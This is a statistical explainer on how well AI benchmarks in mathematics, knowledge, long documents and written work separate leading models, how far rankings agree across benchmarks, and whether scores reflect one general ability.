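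Test writers can still produce questions with known answers that these models often fail. Mathematicians keep proving new results, and a test writer can turn one into a question before it appears in training data. MathArena does this with recent research papers, and GPT-5.5 scored only 74% on its research-level questions, compared with 98% on the olympiad. Getting enough of these questions is harder. Detecting even an 8-point gap takes about 280 problems in a paired comparison near 65% accuracy. FrontierMath is the only research-level test described here with more than 280 problems, and Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the original ones.

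A few hundred fresh, well-checked problems could therefore rank the leading models for a while, but someone would have to keep paying for new ones. Until such a set exists, a buyer can combine results from several tests. Lee combined Epoch's mathematics benchmarks and gave Astra a record score of 170, four points above its score on the general index.

### Knowledge

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, both multiple-choice tests, were the usual measures of academic knowledge before 2026. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 ten-option questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions. Experts with PhDs average 65% on GPQA Diamond, and skilled non-experts reach only 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. The best models scored between 83% and 88% by late 2025. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, says that GPQA and MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro,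 are no longer strong signals of progress.

MMLU-Pro is large enough that it could still produce statistically significant differences between models. If two models scored about 90%, a one-point gap would be 2.6 standard errors, even without comparing their answers question by question. But that gap would be only 120 questions, and a few hundred faulty or ambiguous ones could easily account for it, a problem that adding more questions doesn't correct.

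The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to replace such tests. It has 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects, some with images. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected questions that existing models could answer. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8%. GPT-5 had reached 25.3% by August 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools.

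Some of that rise comes from tools rather than better knowledge. Tools let a model look things up and run calculations, which added about 11 points to GPT-5.5's score. The highest score a model can earn with correct answers is also uncertain. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions may be wrong. If so, a model loses points for answering those questions correctly, and two leading models' scores could differ mainly because one reproduces the wrong answers more often.

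HLE-Diamond, the refined version of HLE, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the gap came entirely from the knowledge half, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%.

The four-point lead therefore depends on the equal split between the two halves. Opus would have led by 6.4 points if 80% of the questions had tested knowledge, and by 1.6 if only 20% had. A buyer who mainly needs a model to recall specialist facts should use the 8-point gap on the knowledge half. One who mainly needs reasoning should treat the models as approximately tied. Their reasoning scores were equal, but with 500 questions either model could still have a true lead of 3 or 4 points, even in a paired comparison.

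HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with an image, so a model that reads images poorly could score lower even if its knowledge is good. For a buyer who works only with text, the score on the other 728 questions would be a better guide.

HLE-Diamond still easily separates stronger models from weaker ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the Intelligence Index in October, scored 37%, far behind Opus. Artificial Analysis found the gap between open and closed models widest on this test and on Terminal-Bench-Science.

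### Long documents and all-pass scoring

Long-form reasoning can mean reading a long input, working through many steps, or writing a long output. Mathematics tests already cover working through many steps. FrontierMath, for example, lets a model use up to a million tokens (pieces of words) per problem, though the grader receives only the short final answer. Reading long inputs and writing long outputs need separate tests.

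AA-LCR tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis removed it from the Intelligence Index in October 2026 but kept GDP.pdf, a test from Surge AI with 100 tasks in ten fields. For each task, a professional wrote a question about a real PDF from their field, and Surge included it only if at least two leading models got it seriously wrong. Each task has a rubric listing specific things the answer must contain or avoid, and a model judges whether the answer meets each requirement.

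The tester can turn the verdicts into a score in two ways. Average credit is the share of criteria that an answer meets. All-pass scoring gives 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose every task has 13 criteria, model A meets each criterion 95% of the time, model B meets each 90% of the time, and misses are independent. Under all-pass scoring, A will pass 51% of the tasks (0.95^13) and B will pass 25% (0.90^13).

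| Scoring method | Model A | Model B | Gap | Gap in standard errors, with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 4.9 |
| All-pass | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 3.9 |

In this example, all-pass scoring makes the gap between the models five times as wide but the noise more than six times as large, because it treats an answer with one miss the same as an answer with ten. It therefore separates the models slightly less well, even though the wider gap makes it look far more discriminating.

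Real results show a similar widening near the top. An earlier leaderboard from Surge AI gives both scores:

| Model | All criteria met | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 11 points on all-pass scoring but only about 4 on average credit. Among the weakest models, average credit shows the larger differences. Mistral Large 3 and Nova 2 Pro tie on all-pass scoring, although Mistral meets far more of the criteria. The top two models swap places between the two measures, but both gaps are so small that the swap probably means nothing.

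These figures also show that GPT-5.5's misses cluster in certain tasks. If it met each of 13 criteria with an independent chance of 77%, it would pass about 3% of the tasks, but it passed 25%. All-pass scoring therefore partly measures how errors are distributed. For example, on ten tasks with ten criteria each, two models that each miss ten criteria both earn 90% average credit. The model that misses five criteria in each of two tasks passes 80% of the tasks, while the model that misses one in every task passes none.

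All-pass scoring, which fails an answer that misses any criterion, suits a buyer who will use answers without checking them. In an example that Artificial Analysis published, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria on a question about subtypes of a genetic disorder but failed because it presented a related syndrome as a separate subtype. That error could mislead a doctor relying on the answer, but a researcher who planned to check it against the document might still find the rest useful.

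Mistakes by the judge matter more under this rule. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, and those mistakes are independent, about 12% of perfect answers to 13-criterion tasks will fail. Judges can also be too lenient. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found that several judges inflated scores. Llama 4 Maverick inflated them the most, by up to 0.36 on average, on a scale where human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. A lenient judge affects the ranking most when some models' errors are harder to spot than others'.

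GDP.pdf doesn't separate the current leaders. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard had GPT-6.1 Sol at 35% in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%, Muse Wonder Full at 33.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 31.4%. Late that month, Artificial Analysis had a different leader, Gemini 4 Neon at 33.4%, which Surge hadn't listed. With one run per task, a paired comparison needs a gap of about 9 points to tell GPT-6.1 Sol from another model, and roughly a dozen models on Surge's list are within that distance. Five runs per task would reduce the required gap to about 4 points at best, which still wouldn't separate the first four models. They all fail about two thirds of the tasks, so a better model could score well above them.

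### Written work and pairwise judging

A rubric works less well for a long report, because two reports can meet the same criteria and still differ greatly in quality. Graders can instead compare two responses to the same task and choose the better one. AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks, uses this method to grade spreadsheets, presentations and memos that models produce from the files of a simulated business project. Artificial Analysis combines comparisons of success on a rubric, quality of analysis and quality of presentation.

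The results become Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the standard scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model's work will beat the other's:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model with a 50-point lead should win 57% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%. If graders compared two equally good models once on each of 91 tasks, the standard error of the win rate would be about 5 points. A model would have to win about 60% of the comparisons, equivalent to a lead of roughly 70 points, for the difference to be significant. Comparisons with other models add some information, but the tasks provide less than independent tasks would because they come from only four scenarios.

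Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1812 in October 2026, ahead of Opus 5.5, which led the whole index. A buyer who needs reports and presentations therefore has some reason to test Sonnet first. But the rating only compares models with each other, so the leader could rate highly even if no employer would accept any of the models' work. GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 workplace tasks, compares models' work with people's instead. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees a model's deliverable and a professional's without knowing which is which, so the win rate measures how often the model matches or beats a person.

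Ratings also need error ranges, which Hemingway-bench publishes. Its judges are professional writers who assess creative, business and everyday writing. In November, Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1110 (95% interval 1091 to 1130), followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 1105 (1084 to 1126). On the standard scale, a five-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so few readers would notice the difference even if it is real.

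Other tests of written work also use rubrics but change the pass mark. DAYJOB: Tax, another Surge test, has 50 assignments that draw on 1,789 client files, and an attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric. This is more forgiving than all-pass scoring only when the rubric is long, because missing one of 13 equally weighted criteria leaves 92%, which fails. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 10.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6% and Opus 5.5 9.2%, but 50 assignments are too few to rank models this close together. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test with 120 private tasks, is stricter. It gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a serious invented claim, and it uses three judges to reduce the effect of one judge's mistakes.

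### Where the tests stand

Scores are from October and November 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Subject | Test | Size | Top scores | Remaining separation among the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2%; fifth place 98.2% (late 2025) | None |
| Mathematics | AIME | 30 a year | 98.1%, 96.9%, 96.9% (April 2026) | None |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | GPT-6 Astra 98% (September 2026) | None; only one problem left to gain |
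| Mathematics | Riemann-bench | Probably 125 attempts | 83.2%, 81.6%, 80.0% | None clear among the first six |
| Mathematics | First Proof, third round | 10 | 9 with a harness; GPT-6 Astra alone 7 | Too small to tell |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | GPT-6 Astra 3%; four others 0% (September 2026) | Little, because it is still too hard |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 87.7%; fifth place 82.9% (late 2025) | Little |
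| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Claude Fable 5.2 74.2%, with tools | Some, but wrong answer keys make small gaps doubtful |
| Knowledge | HLE-Diamond, knowledge half | 500 | Opus 5.5 58%, GPT-6 Astra 50% | Clear between these two |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond, reasoning half | 500 | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 78% | None between these two |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf | 100 | 35.0%, 34.2%, 33.2% | None among at least the first four |
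| Written work | AA-Briefcase | 91, in four scenarios | Claude Sonnet 5.5 1812 Elo | Uncertain, with so few scenarios |
| Written work | DAYJOB: Tax | 50 | 10.8%, 9.6%, 9.2% | None among the first three |

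## How far benchmarks in different subjects agree on rankings

Across a wide range of models, benchmarks in different subjects mostly agree on rankings. They agree much less on the few leading models that a buyer is choosing between, so a buyer who can't find a mathematics test that separates those models can't safely assume that a coding or knowledge test would rank them in the same order. The published figures for agreement also depend heavily on which models the researchers included.

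### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares each model's rank on one test with its rank on another. If d is the difference between the two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of models and counts how often both tests put the same one ahead:

Kendall's correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

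The table below ranks five models from October 2026 on Terminal-Bench-Science and on the other eight tests in the Intelligence Index combined. The combined scores are the overall scores Artificial Analysis published with Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, subtracted.

| Model | Other eight tests | Rank | Terminal-Bench-Science | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1 | 59% | 2 | 1 |
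| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 2 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54 | 3 | 58% | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48 | 4 | 34% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and only Opus and Astra change places, so Kendall's correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's, so one study's Kendall correlations aren't comparable with another's Spearman correlations. Kendall's is also easier to interpret, because adding 1 and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the same order, here 90%.

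*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with those from four other benchmarks. Kendall's correlation ranged from 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote on chatbot answers, to 0.00 with BrowseComp, a web-browsing test. The paper calls these values descriptive, and five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Two unrelated tests would give 0.60 or more about 12% of the time with that many models, so even the highest figure is weak evidence of agreement.

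### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

Epoch AI calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair of benchmarks in a set where each pair shared at least five models. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories.

The page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the two category figures. Epoch AI's newsletter lists 15 benchmarks and gives the higher figure for pairs in the same category, which is probably correct.

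Two tests from the same subject agree on how to order models only slightly more often than two from different subjects. If scores follow bell curves and the relationship between tests is a straight line, a Spearman correlation of 0.79, the same-subject figure, means that two tests put about 80% of model pairs in the same order. At 0.68, the figure for different subjects, it is about 75%. Epoch treats the high agreement across subjects as a reason to summarise models with a single number, its Capabilities Index.

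### Old and weak models raise agreement

In the five-model example, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.5 for the top three models. Adding Kimi and Haiku raises it to 0.9, and adding DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which comes last on both rankings, raises it to 0.94. The tests still rank Opus and Astra in opposite orders, and those are the two models a buyer would most want to compare.

Improvement from older to newer models can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Suppose two tests each rank ten models from 2023 and ten from 2026. Both put every newer model above every older one, but their rankings within each group of ten are unrelated. Spearman's correlation would be about 0.75, slightly higher than Epoch's median of 0.73. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore not enough on its own to show that two tests agree about current models.

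Epoch gives a similar warning about its own data. Its results on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests. Epoch adds that current models do differ on METR's measure and FrontierMath, despite the high correlations.

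### Comparing only the leaders lowers agreement

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and GPQA Diamond (science), mostly from the developers' own reports. The Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.72. But the top five coding models were only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, while their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points.

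The coding scores of those five models give almost no information about which is better at science. In Amin's data, each extra point on SWE-bench Verified is associated with about half a point more on GPQA Diamond. A 1.3-point coding lead therefore predicts a 0.7-point science lead, but such predictions are typically off by about 8 points.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation among all models, and let u be the standard deviation of the selected models' scores divided by that of all models, on the test used to select them. Then:

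correlation among selected models = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If coding and science scores correlate at r = 0.72, the correlation falls to 0.46 among models with half the original spread in coding scores, and to 0.25 among models with a quarter of it. The underlying relationship is the same in all three cases, but the leaders differ too little in coding for it to be visible. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter at every level, which is doubtful near 100%.

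### Noise lowers agreement further

Random error in either test also weakens the correlation. Measurement precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from real differences between them. If the errors on the two tests are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(precision of test A × precision of test B)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and both tests have a precision of 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula is for correlations between scores, but it is a reasonable guide for ranks too.

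A test's precision depends on which models are compared, because a narrower group has less real variation and about the same noise. Liu and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Verified fall from 0.994 over all entries to 0.475 over the top ten. If these figures are treated as estimates of precision, the top ten's scores would have a correlation of at most about 0.69 (the square root of 0.475) with any other test, even a noiseless one. An observed correlation of 0.6 could then reflect a true correlation of about 0.87 (0.6 divided by 0.69). This correction is only rough with so few entries, and it can even give impossible correlations above 1.

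Noise may also explain some disagreements that researchers attribute to a test's content. *Benchmark²* reports Kendall correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024 and other mathematics tests, which it attributes to AIME's unusual difficulty. But AIME has just 30 problems, and the resulting sampling error would lower a correlation by about 12% even if the other test were perfectly precise.

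### How the choice of models and reference test changes the answer

Developers of a new benchmark often compare its rankings with those of an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, later retitled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. They used results up to January 2024, covering over 40 benchmarks and more than 200 models.

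Agreement between benchmarks depended heavily on which models were compared. Kendall's correlation between LMArena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Benchmarks agreed less on groups of models ranked next to each other than on random groups of the same size, especially when the groups were small. For these neighbouring models, the average correlation was just below 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. At a correlation of 0.3, two benchmarks put only 65% of model pairs in the same order. According to the paper, benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

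The choice of reference test also affected the measured agreement. AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, had a correlation of 0.82 with LMArena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although researchers use LMArena and MT-Bench to measure similar abilities. A developer could therefore report strong or mediocre agreement by choosing one or the other as the reference.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining several reference benchmarks, using at least ten models chosen at random from the full range, and judging a correlation against those of other benchmarks instead of a fixed threshold. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. But a random sample from the full range mostly shows whether a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For choosing between leading models, their advice to report separate results for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring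 models is more useful. Their standard for agreement is also lenient, because a benchmark passes if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average. If the correlations were normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks would pass even if all of them agreed poorly.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suspected that benchmarks disagreed because some models had seen more practice material for certain tests. They gave 61 small models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

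Without the extra training, the study's two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, had a correlation of 0.55, lower than the average of 0.64 between mathematics and commonsense tests. With the extra training, the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA was 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a training set also brought the rankings on these two tests closer together. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it were already consistent and remained so.

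Zhang and colleagues trained only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so unequal preparation may explain less of the disagreement among frontier models. Buyers also use a model without training it further. A higher score that comes from the developer's extra preparation is a good reason to choose a model if the preparation also helps with the buyer's own work, but it is misleading if the preparation helps only on the test.

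### Whether tests with the same label agree more

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published the largest recent comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four that ranked models partly by whether they used the expected answer format, which left 48 for the main analysis.

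Capability tests with the same label agreed on model rankings no more than tests with different labels, leaving out summarisation, which did stand apart. The average Spearman correlation was the same for both groups to two decimal places. The difference was −0.01 among models released before October 2024 and 0.00 among later ones. If the labels described different abilities, two reasoning tests should agree more than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

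Desai and colleagues also tested whether predictions of individual answers improved when they gave each model a separate ability for each of two benchmarks instead of one ability for both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge test, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning tests.

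This looks at odds with Epoch's 0.79 and 0.68, but differences between the studies could explain it. Desai and colleagues' reasoning label covers school mathematics, legal arguments and matching database records, so two tests with that label may have little in common. Their models could write only five tokens on multiple-choice questions and were asked for just the final answer on the MATH benchmark. This left little room to reason in writing and may have made the reasoning tests more like tests of recall. The models also range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, which raises the correlations both within and between labels, and they include none of the late-2026 leaders.

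The format of a test may matter as much as its subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and found that those graded by a model judge ranked models similarly. Once they accounted for this, benchmarks with the same subject label no longer agreed more than those with different labels. But only one refusal test was graded without a model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests used one, so the evidence that format outweighs subject depends heavily on that one refusal test.

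### Disagreement among the leaders in October 2026

Six different models led the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2 | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
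| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 Elo |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |

The number of different leaders is poor evidence that each of these models has its own speciality. If ten models were equally good at everything and luck decided which came first, nine tests would have about six different leaders on average. A buyer therefore has to look at the size of particular gaps.

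Opus leads Astra by four points on HLE-Diamond and trails it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science, a change of eight points. In a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5, that change is between 1.3 and 2.2 standard errors, depending on how much the three runs per task on Terminal-Bench-Science reduce the noise. This range includes the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two models may have different strengths, but Opus could also be as good as Astra at what both tests measure. Astra's lead on CritPt v2, the physics test, makes a real advantage in science somewhat more likely.

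Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much harder to explain by chance. Kimi is 31 points behind the leader on HLE-Diamond and 29 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If it were that far behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it would almost never come first, because the standard error of a gap on 66 tasks is only about 8 points even with one run per task. Kimi is probably much better at general terminal work than at scientific research tasks, even when both are done in a terminal. We can't tell from the scores whether this comes from a broad skill or from training on tasks like those in the test.

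### Finding out why two tests agree or disagree

The same correlation can have several causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Result | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | The comparison includes old or weak models | Recalculate with only the models under consideration |
| High agreement | Both tests depend on a shared ability | See whether agreement holds with new questions and another format |
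| High agreement | Developers trained for both tests | See whether agreement falls on new, private questions |
| High agreement | The tests are redundant | See whether they agree more than overall capability would predict |
| Low agreement | Noise or saturation | See whether each test agrees with itself |
| Low agreement | Unequal preparation or different settings | Run all models with the same settings on new questions |
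| Low agreement | One test measures a distinct skill | See whether the same models do well on other tests of that skill |

Noise is the easiest cause to check if the tester has the results for each question. The tester splits a benchmark's questions into two random halves and calculates the correlation, h, between models' scores on them. The precision of the full test is about 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.54 between halves gives a precision of 0.70. A test with low precision among the leading models will rank them differently from every other test, whatever it measures.

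Saturation also lowers agreement between benchmarks. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test of materials science, but Chen and colleagues found them 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat, which also covers materials. In this case, the disagreement is a reason to drop MaScQA.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges of other models' answers on two benchmarks that differ in both the spread of scores and the skill tested. The judges' scores for agreement with the correct verdicts fell within 13.5 points on MT-Bench but ranged over 60.4 points on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench could move a judge several places. MT-Bench asks which answer people prefer, while JudgeBench asks which is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 19th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 16th to 5th. Either the unequal spread or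 the difference in skills could explain moves this large, and a second test of objective correctness would help to show which.

Differences in settings can look like differences in skill. Amin calculated how far each model's GPQA Diamond score was from what its coding score predicted. For GPT-5.4, this gap changed by 7.8 points between two effort settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond than predicted. The standard error on the benchmark's 198 questions is about 3 points, so luck with the questions is an unlikely explanation. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher than predicted, so Sonnet's result doesn't show that all of Anthropic's models from that period were weak at science.

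High agreement is harder to interpret, because a strong model tends to do well on most tests. Two tests that each have a correlation of 0.9 with overall capability, and nothing else in common, would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The median correlation between Epoch's benchmarks and its Capabilities Index is 0.90, so overall capability alone could explain even the 0.79 correlation between benchmarks in the same category. This comparison is rough, because the index includes those same benchmarks, which makes 0.90 somewhat too high. Factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities a set of scores reflects, can test more directly whether benchmarks share anything beyond overall capability.

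Two benchmarks can rank a group of models almost identically and still draw on different knowledge. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* studied 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found uniformly high correlations between benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it then identified the words in ordinary text that models that scored well on it were good at predicting. The overlaps between these sets of words varied more than the score correlations did. If two benchmarks draw on different knowledge, a future model could do well on one and badly on the other, even though their current rankings agree.

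## Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability or several

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. One broad ability could produce this pattern, but so could several separate abilities that developers improve at the same time. If there is only one ability, a buyer can choose a model for any job by its score on a single index, but if there are several, a model with a lower index score may be better for a particular job. Correlations between pairs of benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, so researchers analyse all the scores together and look for the smallest number of underlying quantities that could reproduce them.

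### Finding the main dimensions in a table of scores

Suppose five models take two mathematics tests and two tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with many steps:

| Model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Maths average minus agent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 33 | 37 | 46 | 44 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 46 | 54 | 50 | 0 |
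| D | 57 | 53 | 66 | 64 | 60 | −10 |
| E | 74 | 76 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 10 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Here the first component gives all four tests the same weight, so it is equivalent to the average, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. The second adds the mathematics scores and subtracts the agentic ones, and accounts for 9%. The average alone reproduces every score to within 7 points, and including the second component reduces the maximum error to 4 points.

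Factor analysis starts from an assumption about how the scores arise:

score on a test = loading × factor + part specific to that test

The factor is an underlying quantity that varies between models, and the loading is how strongly the test depends on it. With several factors, the formula has one such term for each. The specific part covers random error and any skill that only this test needs. Principal components mix the specific part with what the tests share, so factor analysis is better for checking whether tests share an ability. A factor that accounts for much of the variation across all the tests is called a general factor.

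Both methods find a largest component even in random numbers. A common safeguard is parallel analysis. The researcher fills many tables of the same size with random numbers and keeps the largest component from the real data only if it exceeds the largest one in 95% of the random tables. The second largest is then compared with the second largest in each random table, and so on.

### Epoch AI's general component and "Claudiness"

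Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of the benchmark scores.

The second component is only borderline by the random-data rule. It gives positive weights to agentic tests such as OSWorld, where a model operates a computer, and negative weights to FrontierMath Tier 4 and vision tests. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, which gave the component its name. The five lowest are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component doesn't just measure overall strength.

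Epoch AI notes that this pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, which is some reason to think it is real. But many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns already in the data. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the pattern isn't good evidence that current Claude models are weak at mathematics.

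### One dominant factor across 12 benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a larger test on scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they stand in for paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of agents that deal with simulated customers, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data.

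The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. If each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, the first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79%, which is above the limit of 1.79 from random data. The second component accounts for 0.91 units, below its limit of 1.57, so the rule keeps only one factor.

Zhu's headline figure is that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. Zhu extracted three factors, whose sums of squared loadings were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and divided the first by the total. The rule had kept only one factor, which would have made the share 100% by definition.

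The exact share deserves little weight. It rises to 90.2% when each model appears only once, and to 94.5% when the analysis uses ranks instead of scores. When Zhu re-estimated the factors to predict economic scores, the first factor alone accounted for 11% of their variation, while a plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%. A factor that measured general ability well should do about as well as the average. The high correlations and the large first component are better evidence that one dimension dominates.

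### Release date and model size

A general factor can also come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose the five models in the first table came out one per quarter, from A to E. Their averages rise by exactly 10 points a quarter, so release date predicts the first component perfectly. Subtracting each test's trend removes that component, and the difference between mathematics and agentic work then accounts for 87% of the remaining variance. A developer could have produced these scores with one research advance each quarter that helped on every test, or with separate teams working on mathematics and agents. Release date is a confounder because scores on every test rise with it, which can make them correlate even if nothing else connects them.

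In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu clustered 409 configurations by their factor scores and got two groups, which differed mainly in overall strength and age. The stronger group had a median release date of March 2026, and the weaker one had a median of September 2025.

Subtracting the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points just missed Zhu's pass mark of 15, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date probably explains part of the general factor, but this sample is too small to tell how much. The random-data rule still keeps one factor after the adjustment, so the benchmarks seem to share more than a common trend. The adjustment also removes real progress,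 since newer models are better partly because developers have improved their training methods.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether model size explains the agreement between tasks, using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and rose with the number of parameters. Subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

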